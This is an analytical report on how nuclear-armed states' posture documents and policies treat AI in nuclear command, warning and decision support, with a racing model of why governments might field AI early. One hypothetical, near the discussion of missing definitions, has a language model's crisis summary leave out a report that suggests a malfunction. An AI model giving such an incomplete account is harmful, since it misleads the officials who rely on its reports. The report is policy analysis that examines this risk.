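# Nuclear posture reviews and the early fielding of AI in nuclear command

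## What is a nuclear posture document, and where does AI enter nuclear command?

A nuclear posture review is a government's periodic statement of what its nuclear weapons are for, how it deploys them and how it controls them. In the United States, the Department of Defense writes the Nuclear Posture Review in consultation with other departments, chiefly Energy, which builds the warheads, and State. The review has no fixed schedule, but every administration from Bill Clinton's to Joe Biden's produced one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, cites those of 2010, 2018 and 2022. A typical review describes the threats the country faces and sets out declaratory policy, which is the state's public position on when and how it would use nuclear weapons. It also covers which forces the government will keep, retire or buy, and its position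 on arms control and on confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notifications, which reduce mistrust without limiting weapons.

The instructions on where to aim missiles are in a separate set of classified documents. The president signs guidance on using nuclear weapons, the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which would run nuclear operations, writes the war plans. The public sees little of this beyond an occasional short report, such as the one the Pentagon released in November 2024.

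A review also shapes what the military buys. In the 2018 review, for example, the Pentagon committed to keep adopting new technology for displaying and analysing information to support the president's decisions. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, describes what followed. A senior military panel approved the high-level requirements for a decision-support tool, and the Air Force took charge of developing it. Decision-support software sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for a person who decides. The panel acted in early 2018, within weeks of the review's publication, so the project was probably already under way and the review gave it political backing. The Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising the command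 system from 2025 through 2034.

Other nuclear-armed states publish less. Britain sets out its nuclear policy inside wider defence reviews, most recently the Strategic Defence Review of 2025. France's president states the country's doctrine in a speech, usually once a term. Russia has a short public decree on the principles of nuclear deterrence, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024. China has no dedicated document and states its policy in white papers on defence and arms control.

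### From sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, support decision-making and carry orders to the forces. The American version has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) explains that NC3 must meet two conflicting demands, ensuring that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that they never work otherwise.

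Early warning comes first. Satellites, radars and analysts detect and assess a possible missile attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and radars in Alaska, Greenland and England detect the missile itself some minutes later. Under the rule of dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor based on different physical principles must confirm an attack before the military treats it as real. Human analysts also weigh the data against the international situation, and a conference of commanders then compares sources. The two-sensor rule protects against a fault in one sensor, but less well against a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Defective software that merged the satellite and radar feeds could cause such a failure.

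The most detailed public account of the timing is *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), which works through a Russian missile attack on the United States minute by minute. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, and was for decades a leading critic of quick launch.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile's hot plume and alert the warning centres |
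| 4 | Warning teams report their initial confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight; teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves their identity with a code |
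| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and prepare the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to launch |

In this sequence, the president hears about the threat and the options before the radars detect anything. Hays likewise thinks that indications from the current warning satellites might be enough to wake the president. The radars report while the president is deliberating, so any software that raised or lowered the analysts' confidence at minute four would do so before the main cross-check.

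Blair estimates that the president would have about seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, gives twelve at most. These figures are not independent measurements, because the real procedures are classified and the Congressional Research Service (2024) itself relies on Blair for the speed of execution: about a minute for the war room to act and two for the Minuteman missiles to fire. Blair's own 2019 timeline is slower, with about four and a half minutes between the order and the first launch. The president's time also depends on where the incoming missile is launched. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons.

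Chambers and colleagues argue that the president and advisers would move back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, rather than proceed in one direction from alarm to launch. They consider a nuclear strike a possible result but not the expected one. A president can take as long as they like. The pressure to decide quickly comes from the fear that the country will lose its silo-based missiles, its leadership or its means of sending the order if the president waits.

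That fear is the reason for launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. By Blair's figures, the last American land-based missiles leave at about the minute when the first Russian warheads arrive. Hays separates launch on warning from launch under attack, which would follow the first detonations, and from riding out the attack and retaliating later. (Usage varies, and others use "launch under attack" for a launch while the enemy's missiles are still in flight.) Riding out an attack requires the ability to retaliate afterwards, called second-strike capability, which submarines mainly provide. The US government keeps elements of all three options in its plans and does not say which it would choose. According to the National Security Archive (2019), hints surfaced in the early 1980s that prompt launch had become embedded in Pentagon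 policy, and the end of the Cold War did not change the alert status of the Minuteman force. Critics fear inadvertent use, meaning nuclear use caused by error, false warning or misjudgement. Many of them want de-alerting, meaning physical or procedural changes that lengthen the time needed to launch.

The minutes and layout described above are American. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a simpler Chinese system with little Cold War hardware to refit, which lets China adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan run centralised systems under collective authorities led by their prime ministers, with command hubs close to the political centre. That layout needs less infrastructure but raises the worry that a single failure could disable the system.

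### Old automation and new

Computers have been part of this chain since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defence network processed radar data and guided interceptors towards bombers. The first missile-warning radars filtered cluttered returns automatically, and by the 1970s warning satellites automatically recognised missile plumes by their infrared signatures. Most of this is rule-based automation, in which engineers specify the conditions and the same input always gives the same output. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe missile warning as still rule-based, with software identifying a launch and its trajectory and human operators validating the result. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the existing systems semi-automated.

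In machine learning, by contrast, engineers feed an algorithm many examples, and it finds its own patterns in them. In deep learning, which is used in modern image recognition, the patterns are stored in many layers of numerical weights, and even the designers may be unable to say why the system classified a particular object as it did. Large language models are deep-learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text. They can summarise reports, write code and propose plans on almost any subject, but they can also give different answers to the same question.

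Rule-based AI programs have been part of nuclear command for decades, but we can infer little about the other two types from that history. Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow, predict and verify.

There is little public evidence of language models in nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues judge it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated, and they cite two arrangements. OpenAI has let cleared researchers at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories test its reasoning models, and Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate what its models can do in the nuclear domain. But those laboratories design and maintain warheads rather than run warning centres or transmit launch orders, and evaluating a model's nuclear risks does not amount to deploying it.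 The two arrangements show little more than that the government has access to such models and is interested in them.

Officials usually describe the human role in AI-assisted nuclear command with the word "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can only intervene to stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to stop it. These phrases don't specify which human or which action. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that one general at a 2025 symposium used "human in the loop" for the president deciding whether to use a weapon, while another on the same panel used it for someone checking that the transmitted data are right. In either role, a person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency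 to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### From the maintenance shed to the launch order

Hays found that, as of January 2026, the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Accounts differ on how fast adoption is moving. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, behind planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Two months later, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*, STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among modernisation efforts that also covered NC3. He was describing the Pentagon's programme as a whole, so his remark does not show whether the AI is going into nuclear command or into adjacent systems. The uses officials want for AI are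 better documented, and they range from jobs far from the launch decision to the decision itself.

Maintenance and logistics are the farthest away. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the 2025 symposium that AI could use past data to predict faults, plan upgrades and reduce unexpected interruptions. The US military already uses AI for such work elsewhere. Mishra and Reiner also count predictive maintenance among the established uses in nuclear systems, although their example is research at an Army laboratory, not a tool in service. Defence against hackers is about as far away, and Scharre and Depp mention that work to incorporate AI into NC3 cybersecurity has continued.

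Officials want AI that can route communications, but have not said they have it. Major General Ty Neuman, who directs plans and requirements at the Air Force command responsible for bombers and land-based missiles, described a scenario in which the president sends a message to a crew while signals are travelling in a hundred directions, some of them compromised. No human operator could work out the safest path in time, he said, so AI should find the fastest and most secure one. Routing comes after the decision to launch, but a fault could still delay or lose the launch order.

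AI is used across the armed forces for intelligence analysis. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used it to support analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that NATO declared its Maven Smart System fully operational in August 2026. That system serves allied command generally, not nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in 2024 that he wanted AI to speed up work on surveillance data and on the status of his own forces. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this reaches a nuclear decision. Many NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, and Chambers and colleagues expect advisers in a crisis to draw on whatever information they have. An assessment that an AI system helped to write could therefore reach the president even if no one had decided to put AI into NC3.

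The clearest public example of AI in early warning is Pathfinder, a tool at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. It combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture, which NORAD's operators previously lacked. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in clutter, and Hays describes exploratory work on telling real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight. Saltini and colleagues assume that AI will combine satellite and radar data to confirm threats faster, which is a reasonable guess based on official priorities. It is not public whether any learned model now contributes to the confidence report at minute four.

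Officials have been most open about decision support. Cotton said in October 2024 that STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex, urgent situations. The following month he said that if a president asked how to carry out an instruction, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also said that STRATCOM had no equivalent of the computer in the film *WarGames* and never would. In March 2025 he told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The tools were in development, by Cotton's account, but how far they have progressed is unknown. It is also unclear whether they grew out of the Air Force project of 2018. That year's review did not mention AI, and Chambers and colleagues described the project as a way to give the president better visual displays.

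AI's role in targeting is less clear. Cotton's mention of a couple of minutes implies software that helps draw up strike options, and he named planning as a use for AI. Saltini and colleagues go further and expect AI to update and re-rank target lists as new intelligence arrives, with operators able to override it. They present this as a secondary use and infer it from STRATCOM's priorities and hints in official documents.

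Officials say that AI will not make the decision to launch. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, told the 2025 symposium that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use the weapon. Cotton said the same of STRATCOM's tools, and Congress has adopted a policy statement to similar effect. These assurances leave open whether AI might help to authenticate an order or monitor the electronic locks that keep a warhead from arming without a valid code. Hays considers both uses possible but views them with some unease, because the designers of those locks meant them to slow the process down.

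## What do nuclear-armed states' documents say about AI today?

American generals base their assurances on a few published sentences, and other nuclear-armed governments have issued similar ones. Some of these statements apply only to the decision to use a nuclear weapon, while others also cover the warning and advice before that decision and the transmission of the order after it. Most are policy statements, which the next government can change without a legislature's approval.

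### How the American pledge took shape

The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) commits to keep adapting "new technologies for information display and data analysis" for decision support. This commitment is one item in about three pages on modernising NC3, which also cover satellites, cyber defence, command aircraft and warning sensors. The review sets no limit on what the new technology might do.

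The idea of a limit on AI came from outside the Pentagon. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended that the United States declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Chris McGuire worked for the commission and then at the White House. In ChinaTalk's podcast conversation *Nukes and AI*, he recalled that when he suggested such a statement in mid-2021, puzzled defence officials wondered why anyone would hand that decision to AI. He thinks the sentence got into the next review partly because the department had more pressing things to argue about. Pranay Vaddi, who later ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, remembers it as more deliberate, saying the drafters and the leaders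 who approved the review wanted some language on AI. By both accounts, the wording came from a policy debate, not a technical study of what AI could safely do in nuclear command.

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, published in October 2022, pledges to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. The pledge comes at the end of a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised use. The same paragraph denies that American missiles are on "hair trigger" alert and states that the president is expected to have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios.

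"Informing" is the broadest term. It covers the warning centres' confidence reports and the briefing on options, both of which come before the president decides. "Executing" covers the war room's transmission of the order and the crews' response to it. The word "critical" limits the commitment, but the Pentagon has not published a list of critical actions. The confidence report at minute four of Blair's timeline would surely be on such a list. Software that discards cluttered radar returns before any analyst sees them might not be, although a mistake there could affect every later step.

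McGuire thinks a human must make the first decision to use a nuclear weapon, which is a narrower requirement than the policy's wording suggests. He calls it "profoundly wrong" to read the policy as keeping AI out of NC3, and expects AI throughout the system, above all in early warning and detection. Once nuclear weapons are flying, he assumes that leaders will delegate decisions and that AI may make many of them. Vaddi describes a case for the distant future in which the president approves one strike option and autonomous weapons already in the region attack their targets without further approval. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a human would be in the loop for "executing" the decision in that case. Vaddi adds that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now.

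Congress adopted its own policy on AI in nuclear systems in December 2024, as section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in its entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section opens with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal effect, that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient and help to model how warheads behave. It then states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". This covers the functioning of the weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

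Section 1638 omits the word "informing", which appears in the 2022 pledge. The human action that Congress wants to protect comes after the president has decided, so an AI system that shaped the warning or the options would not breach that principle. Section 1638 is more specific than the pledge in naming the validation of communications, which includes checking that a launch order is genuine. But it contains no prohibition, penalty or reporting duty. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, an announcement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, presents it as ensuring that final authorisation stays under human control. That reading is generous, because the clause says only "should". A bipartisan bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human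 control, but it did not become law.

### Washington in 2026

The second Trump administration did not change the pledge at first. General Cotton repeated the 2022 sentence word for word in his written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, but the administration issued no posture review that year. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a February survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Saalman (2026) concluded that it was unclear whether the pledge still held, although nobody had explicitly overturned it.

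On 3 March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he did not think the department planned a formal nuclear posture review. He said the declaratory policy of the first Trump term was "very good". Two days later he told the House Armed Services Committee that officials were "actually thinking about a nuclear strategy" and would focus on a few problems that he could not discuss in public. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reported both hearings.

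Colby's answer left the status of the AI pledge unclear. If the 2018 review is the guide again, it contains no such pledge to follow. But Colby was praising the 2018 review's declaratory policy, and the 2022 review puts the pledge in its passage on miscalculation and accident, not in its declaratory policy. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023) treats the 2022 review as superseding the 2018 guidance. On that view, the pledge stands until an administration replaces it, and Colby had just said that he had no plans for a new review, the usual way to do so.

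The administration clarified some of this in May, when it promised in its national report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference to retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet that collects such statements, describes this as a reaffirmation of existing policy. The new wording is close to the old but omits the phrase "all actions critical to". The omission could strengthen the pledge, since officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it non-critical. It could also weaken the pledge, because the earlier wording required a human for every critical action, while the new wording might be satisfied by one person somewhere in the warning chain and another in the launch chain. The drafters may only have wanted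 a shorter text.

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump took a step in the other direction by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum 25, Joe Biden's October 2024 directive on the same subject, together with "associated guidance". The main piece of that guidance was a governance framework that the Biden White House had published alongside the memorandum. Its list of prohibited uses included removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions, which turned the 2022 pledge into an instruction to agencies.

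Trump's memorandum does not list the guidance it cancels, but that guidance almost certainly includes the framework. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, so it neither repeats nor rejects the prohibition. Its general safeguards are looser. Agencies must make sure their AI is "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop, who can only intervene, would meet that definition. The White House also ordered a classified annex and a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, both due within 90 days. Either could restore the nuclear prohibition.

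Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, finds more continuity than change in the memorandum. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he points to its requirement that commanders remain accountable for how they use AI, a principle that experts in both parties have long supported. He questions whether this White House will carry it out. For nuclear command, though, a general duty has replaced a specific prohibition, and holding commanders accountable after a nuclear launch would be of little use.

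The memorandum also set a 90-day deadline, which fell on 3 September, for updating Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The current version, from January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained of the original 2012 directive. Anyone proposing to develop such a weapon must go through a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption. Horowitz, who helped to draft the 2023 version, has said that it deliberately avoids the word "loop", which suggests that somebody supervises a weapon continuously from launch to impact. Saalman describes the result as a double vocabulary, with "human judgement"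 for conventional weapons and "human control" for nuclear ones. That may cause trouble for missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of warhead. Because the directive is a policy on weapons, it also does little about software that merges sensor data or drafts options for a president.

The revision was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for a modest update. No new version appears to have been published since. The nuclear strategy was also unfinished when Colby and Admiral Correll of STRATCOM previewed it at a conference near Omaha on 5 August. According to Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), they discussed limited nuclear options, which probably means more short-range and lower-yield weapons, and confirmed that declaratory policy would not change. The article's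 account of their remarks does not mention AI.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The clause will have force only if it is kept in the final act. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the bill's AI limits to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The nuclear clause is stricter than section 1638 because it is a prohibition, but it covers less of the process than the 2022 pledge, leaving out targeting and the information that goes into the decision. On 2 June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee did not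 take it up, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### The other nuclear-armed states

Britain made its commitment public before the United States did. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the government promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever use it makes of AI in its strategic systems. The word "political" makes it clearer than the American text does that the humans in control are elected leaders and not a duty officer. The promise still leaves plenty of room for AI in strategic systems. In August 2022 Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the treaty conference that used the broader "informing and executing" formula. Vaddi recalls the allies adopting versions of the American commitment after the posture review,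 but the review was the last of these texts to be published. American drafts may well have circulated among the allies before then.

France has added little to the joint commitment it made with two allies in 2022. In its national report for the 2026 conference, it recalled that commitment under a heading on the control of nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. French officials therefore support its broad wording.

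Russia's government describes human control of AI in general terms. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. It objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. For the 2026 treaty conference, it reported that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leadership. Both statements are quoted from machine translations, so no argument should depend on a single word. The phrase "a decisive role" describes human involvement without setting a rule for it. It would be compatible with Perimeter, the Soviet-built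 system for getting a retaliatory order to the missiles after an attack on the leadership, provided that a person has to switch it on.

China's most specific statement is a joint one from Xi Jinping's meeting with Biden in November 2024, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's own documents are vaguer. A 2021 position paper at the United Nations called for "relevant weapon systems" to be under human control and for humans to be able to suspend them at any time, which describes a human on the loop. The November 2025 arms control white paper called for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and again for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. Saalman reads this as a return to the older, broader formulation. The white paper does not retract the 2024 statement, and nuclear weapons are presumably "relevant", but it does not say so. It also says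 China is building capabilities for early warning, command and control, and rapid response.

India said almost nothing about AI and nuclear weapons until 2026. A July 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian officials whom Saalman interviewed in 2018 would not discuss the connection. India did have a relevant rule that predated concerns about AI. A 2003 government statement made the Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, the only body that can authorise nuclear use. In February 2026 Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This promise is unqualified, but it covers only decisions and does not mention the warning or advice behind them.

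Pakistan's position is the most indirect. In a submission to the United Nations, it noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", supported the principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. This stops short of promising to follow the principle, although Pakistan has also endorsed a multilateral text with the broader formula. Pakistan's preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", is one of those that Russia rejects.

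Israel has made no comparable statement. It neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it has no public policy on who controls them. North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces is close to the opposite of a pledge. Under it, Kim Jong Un alone commands the weapons, but if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan made in advance. This may mean officers acting on standing orders rather than a computer launching the strike, but the law doesn't specify which.

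### The texts side by side

| Text | Date | Scope | Legal force | Can a successor drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review | 2018 | "Information display and data analysis"; no pledge on human control | Executive policy | The 2022 review superseded it |
| British defence AI strategy | June 2022 | "Human political control" of nuclear weapons | Government policy | Yes |
| US posture review | October 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to start or end nuclear use | Executive policy | Yes, with a new review or other guidance |
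| US Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | "Human judgment over the use of force"; weapons generally | Binding within the Pentagon | Yes; revision ordered in June 2026 |
| US framework under Memorandum 25 | October 2024 | Ban on removing the human from critical "informing and executing" actions | Binding on agencies | Almost certainly dropped in June 2026 |
| US defence act, section 1638 | December 2024 | "Execution" of the president's decisions, weapon functions, validation of communications | Statute, but a statement of policy with no ban | Only if Congress repeals or amends it |
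| Pakistani submission to the UN | 2025 | "Employment decisions" | Political statement | Yes |
| Chinese white paper | November 2025 | "Relevant weapons systems"; nuclear weapons not named in the passage | Political statement | Yes |
| Indian statement in Geneva | February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Political statement | Yes |
| US report to the treaty conference | May 2026 | "Informing and executing" decisions to start or end nuclear use | Political statement | Yes |
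| French report to the treaty conference | 2026 | Recalls the 2022 formula: "informing and executing" | Political statement | Yes |
| Russian report to the treaty conference | 2026 | "A decisive role" for human involvement and judgement | Political statement | Yes |
| US memorandum NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Accountable commanders, controllable systems; nuclear weapons not mentioned | Binding on agencies | Yes |
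| US Senate committee's draft act | June 2026 | The "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | None unless enacted | If enacted, only through Congress |

Section 1638 is the only enacted law on human control in the table, and one of the mildest texts there. A president could automate part of the warning process without asking Congress to change the law. Political statements are easy to withdraw, but they still have some value because a government that publicly drops a pledge will have to explain itself to allies and rivals. However, a government can quietly let a pledge lapse by not repeating it, or change what it counts as a critical action without telling anyone.

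### The missing definitions

None of these governments has defined who the human is. The two American generals used "human in the loop" to mean different people, and both uses fit the wording of the pledge. The British and Russian references to political leadership do not specify who must check the information that reaches those leaders.

The meaning of "human in the loop" is also unclear. According to the Arms Control Association, a 2012 Pentagon policy defines such a system as one that needs a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. CSIS, writing about that year's directive, found that the phrase never appears in department policy. Whichever account is right, a definition about engaging targets does not fit someone reading a threat assessment, who has no target to select or weapon to fire. A definition for nuclear warning would have to specify what that person must be able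 to see, question or refuse, and no government has published such a requirement.

"Control", "involvement" and "judgement" are also undefined. Russia's objection to undefined terms is fair, though its own report relies on two of them. The nuclear pledges don't distinguish rule-based software from machine learning, so it is unclear what a government would have to disclose or give up to keep them.

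Suppose a language model summarises satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence reports during a crisis, and leaves out the one report that suggests a malfunction. An officer reads the summary, finds it plausible and passes it on. The president decides, and crews carry out the order by hand. Indian, British and Chinese officials could describe that sequence as human control. American officials could too, by pointing to the officer's approval, even though theirs is the only wording of the four that covers "informing".

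## Why might governments field AI in nuclear command before it is reliable?

In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022), Peter Rautenbach, then a research fellow at the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, doubted that governments would wait for good evidence that AI was reliable before using it. A government could, for example, refuse to use AI to summarise warning data until it had good evidence that the software rarely left out anything important. But Rautenbach expected the incentive to start early to be so strong that states might end up with "imperfect systems playing critical roles in nuclear command". He thought AI could make nuclear command safer, because it can search far more data than an analyst and is never angry or afraid, and he saw less danger in AI itself than in a rushed integration that ignored the technology's limits.

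In 2022, Rautenbach offered little evidence that governments were rushing. He cited the 2018 posture review's line about new display technology and conceded that public statements were sparse. His claim is a prediction based on incentives, so it depends on how strong they are and whether governments act on them.

### Why a government might not wait

The most general motive is fear of falling behind a rival. Governments can't see inside each other's command systems, and they have fewer treaties to rely on for reassurance than they used to. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes China as on course to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. A planner who knows that China is building up its early warning and command systems, but doesn't know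 how good they are, will find it prudent to assume they are good.

Shorter warning times also put pressure on governments to field AI early. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could all cut the time between detection and impact. If a president has seven minutes to decide and may soon have fewer, software that saves two minutes is attractive even if it sometimes makes mistakes. The pressure is greatest between neighbours such as India and Pakistan.

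Replacing old equipment gives governments a deadline for deciding whether to include AI. The United States is replacing much of its command system in a ten-year programme, and engineers have to settle the requirements years before anything enters service. If planners leave AI out of a new warning centre, they may have to wait decades for the next rebuild, so they have a reason to include whatever is available now. Modular design should weaken this motive because it lets engineers add a component later. It also lets them do so without reopening the safety case for the whole system.

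AI companies release new models every few months, but the military needs much longer to test a nuclear system thoroughly. By the time the testers finish, the model they tested is out of date and a newer version does better on most measures. Officials then have to choose between the model they understand and its untested successor.

The last motive is doubt about surviving a first strike. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that countries are more likely to accept risky forms of autonomy when they fear for their second-strike capability. A government that expects to lose its leaders and radio links in the first minutes of a war may worry more about failing to retaliate than about an occasional false alarm. Soviet leaders built Perimeter for this reason. The motive is weaker for the United States, Britain and France, which keep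 missile submarines at sea. It is stronger for a country with a small arsenal and a fragile command system, such as North Korea, but such a country would also have the least data and money for testing.

### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the tradeoff between speed and safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

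If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But with *n* equally placed teams it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has just made a disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

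*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a competitor close behind lowers its safety level further. Each team is making its best choice given what the others do, so these risks arise even when no team is reckless or misinformed.

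Unlike the race in the model, nuclear command has no finishing line after which only the winner's system counts. Two governments can field faulty warning software at the same time, and either system could start a war. Enmity (*e*) also depends on what the software does. The United States benefits if China's warning system is reliable, because a mistaken Chinese launch becomes less likely. For warning software, *e* should therefore be close to zero, and neither side should want to cut corners. A rival's success with software that finds mobile missiles, however, is a real loss. The result about information doesn't carry over well either, because the teams in the model never exaggerate what they can't see, and defence ministries often do.

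### Two states, two choices

In a simpler game, two states each choose either to test a system fully or to field it early. The numbers are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and the first in each pair is state A's.

| | B tests | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fields early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If government B tests its AI first, government A gets a payoff of 4 by fielding early and 3 by testing. If B fields early, A gets 2 by fielding early and 1 by testing. A therefore does better by fielding early in both cases. B faces the same choice, so both field early and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to test wouldn't help because each side would do better by breaking it.

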